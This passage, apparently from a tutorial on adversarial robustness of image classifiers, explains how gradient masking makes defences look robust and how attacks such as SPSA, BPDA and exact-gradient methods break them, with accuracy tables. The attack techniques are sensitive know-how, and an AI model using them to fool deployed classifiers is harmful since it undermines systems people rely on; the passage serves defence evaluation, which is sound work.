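| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over draws |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

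JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no useful derivative. PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more probable under a generative model, and the gradient vanishes when backpropagated through that long optimisation. SPSA needs only the final output, so neither obstacle affects it. However, PixelDefend is slow to run, which limited the test to 100 images.

The denoiser, by contrast, is an ordinary neural network that does not mask gradients, and PGD through the whole system broke it completely. Its designers missed the weakness because they had tested it on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier.

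SPSA did slightly worse than PGD on the adversarially trained network, as one would expect if the network did not mask its gradients. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, and the two attacks reached similar losses on almost all images. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts of PGD end at similar losses, which also suggests that there is no masking.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) repeated the check on a stronger CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained with extra unlabelled images. The network was 64.9% accurate under SPSA with batches of 8,192 and 40 steps, and 61.1% accurate under PGD. But a third attack, which used gradients to target each wrong class in turn, reduced accuracy to 56.3%. PGD had therefore overstated the network's robustness by about five points, and SPSA did not reveal this. Both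 attacks used the same untargeted loss, so they could fail on the same images.

A bad choice of loss can defeat both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in ballot-reading networks to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If a network's raw output for one class exceeds the other by 110, the losing class has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Cross-entropy and its gradient are then exactly zero. If SPSA used cross-entropy, it would also fail, because it would find no difference between nearby losses. A loss based on the raw outputs, such as the margin, avoids the problem.

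### Replacing only the broken step

SPSA treats the whole classifier as a black box, even if just one step lacks a derivative. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from Athalye and colleagues, replaces only that step with a smooth stand-in, and only in the backward pass. Its simplest case is the earlier straight-through attack, in which the stand-in for a preprocessor $g$ is the identity function:

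$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

If $g$ rounds a pixel from 0.52 to 0.5, the attacker computes the slope of $f$ at 0.5 and applies it to the original pixel. One forward and one backward pass give a slope for every pixel, whereas SPSA used a batch of 8,192. These slopes are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in because its output does not resemble its input. Athalye and colleagues replaced each on–off threshold with a ramp. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' attack. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% achieved by an adversarially trained network without the encoding.

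"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks, which included BPDA and averaging over random draws, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, almost the same as the gradient-free attack SPSA did. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

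An exact gradient is better still when the attacker can compute it. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) attacks defences that clean an image through many small random steps. Backpropagating through all of them normally takes too much memory, so the method stores the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. For one diffusion-based defence on CIFAR-10, the designers had reported 70.6% accuracy under an approximate gradient, and the exact gradient reduced it to 45.7%. A smooth approximation that fits a defence poorly can therefore make it look more robust than it is, just as a masked gradient can.

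### When a gradient-free attack fails

A failed gradient-free attack may only mean that the attacker took too few samples. Uesato and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how easily this can happen on an undefended ImageNet network, which is 75% accurate on ordinary images. Each attack ran for up to 300 steps on 100 images:

| Batch size | Accuracy under SPSA | Under NES | Under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
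| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES performed almost identically, as the error formulas predict. With a batch of 256, either attack would have made an undefended network look somewhat robust, and ZOO would have made it look almost invulnerable.

Gomes ran SPSA with 256 samples and 15 steps on two published CIFAR-10 defences. One defence was 73% accurate under SPSA and 73.5% under PGD, and the other was 67% and 67.5% accurate. AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, reduced both to 39%. By the earlier formula, 256 pairs give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.28 on a CIFAR-10 image, so SPSA may have been too weak to expose the masking. PGD with no perturbation limit, a test that needs less computation, revealed masking in one of the two defences. It left that defence 4% accurate on a sample of images,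 even though an unlimited attacker can turn every image into the same grey square.

Classifiers that make random choices are also difficult to attack, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that they were the most common kind to defeat the gradient-free attacks of the time. Each query uses a fresh random draw, so differences between queries are noisy. If each loss has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\delta=0.01$, the measured slope has an error of about 7. For a gradient of length 1, the true slope along a $\pm1$ pattern is typically about 1, so the attacker needs roughly 50 times as many pairs of queries as without the noise. PopSkipJump later handled random labels, but it needed many queries.

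Researchers testing their own defence can control its randomness, and Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing it to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the researchers can restore the randomness gradually and check whether the attack succeeds less often.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Some defences for remote services add noise to the input or the class scores to spoil gradient estimates, but an attacker can average this noise away by repeating queries. The gradient confusion defence, which Javeri and colleagues proposed in 2026, instead adds a bias that never changes the top label. The bias is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same altered scores.

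For each query, the defence looks for altered scores whose loss $\tilde L$ has a gradient pointing as far as possible from that of the true loss $L$. It limits the total change in the scores to about 0.5. Randomness enters only in the theory, where each query gets the true scores with probability $p$ and the altered ones otherwise. For attacks that estimate gradients, Javeri and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps

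$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\|\nabla L_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{C(p)}{p\sqrt T}-\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\langle\nabla L_t,\nabla\tilde L_t\rangle$$

where the gradients are those of the smoothed losses. If the true and altered gradients point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative and the right-hand side grows. Javeri and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs more steps. But the right-hand side is only an upper limit. Raising it weakens the attacker's guarantee of progress without proving that progress is slower. At $p=0$, which is how the actual defence works, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit at all.

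Their result for random search is more direct. When the search takes very small steps, a comparison between two images gives the wrong answer with probability at least $(1-p)^2\,\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. At $p=0$, this lower bound is 15% for an angle of 27 degrees and 50% for a right angle.

In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel and at most 1,000 queries, the attacks had these success rates:

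| Defence | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise on the input | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise on the raw outputs | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling of the raw outputs | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Successful Square Attacks on gradient confusion took only 11 queries on average, so attacks that did not succeed almost immediately rarely succeeded within the query cap.

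The measured angles seem too small to explain such large effects. Along Square Attack's path on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees. An attacker following a gradient 27 degrees off would still make 89% of the ideal progress on a small step. One possible explanation is that the altered scores jump irregularly between nearby images, which would confuse an attacker without affecting these angles.

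Javeri and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence, using Square Attack on a vision transformer. Averaging ten repeated queries succeeded on 24.0% of ImageNet images, and an attack that reverses direction when it stalls succeeded on 30.1%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary Square Attack under a per-pixel limit. Averaging could hardly have helped, since the defence is deterministic and returns the same answer each time. A more demanding test would use HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs only labels, because the defence leaves the classifier's labels unchanged. A white-box attacker could bypass the defence.

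### How many queries are enough?

The right budget depends on the claim being tested. A test capped at 1,000 queries can show that a defence makes attacks on a remote service more expensive, although 1,000 queries cost little at the price quoted earlier. Such a test provides little evidence about whether adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificial limits on an attacker's computation, since a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

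Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. They note that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries per image are not abnormal. Uesato and colleagues' 2018 settings allow over 800,000 queries for an image on which the attack never succeeds. Many evaluations use far fewer. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) rules out gradient masking using Square Attack, capped at 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack, capped at 3,000. These attacks succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, against 31.5% for BPDA with averaging. That is the expected order for a classifier without gradient masking, but a larger query budget might have reversed it.

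If an attack fails, a researcher should run it with the same budget on the undefended classifier before trusting the result. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least one hard-label attack, which doesn't use scores and so is unaffected if they are masked or saturated, and testing 10,000 or more random perturbations per image as a basic check. SPSA is still used alongside gradient attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for masking in classifiers that compare each input with stored training examples.

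Random defences also need to be run repeatedly when their final accuracy is measured. Du and colleagues re-evaluated an earlier attack on the diffusion-based defence and found 55.5% accuracy when they cleaned each adversarial image once and 61.6% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 cleanings. With their own exact-gradient attack, the same change lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8%.
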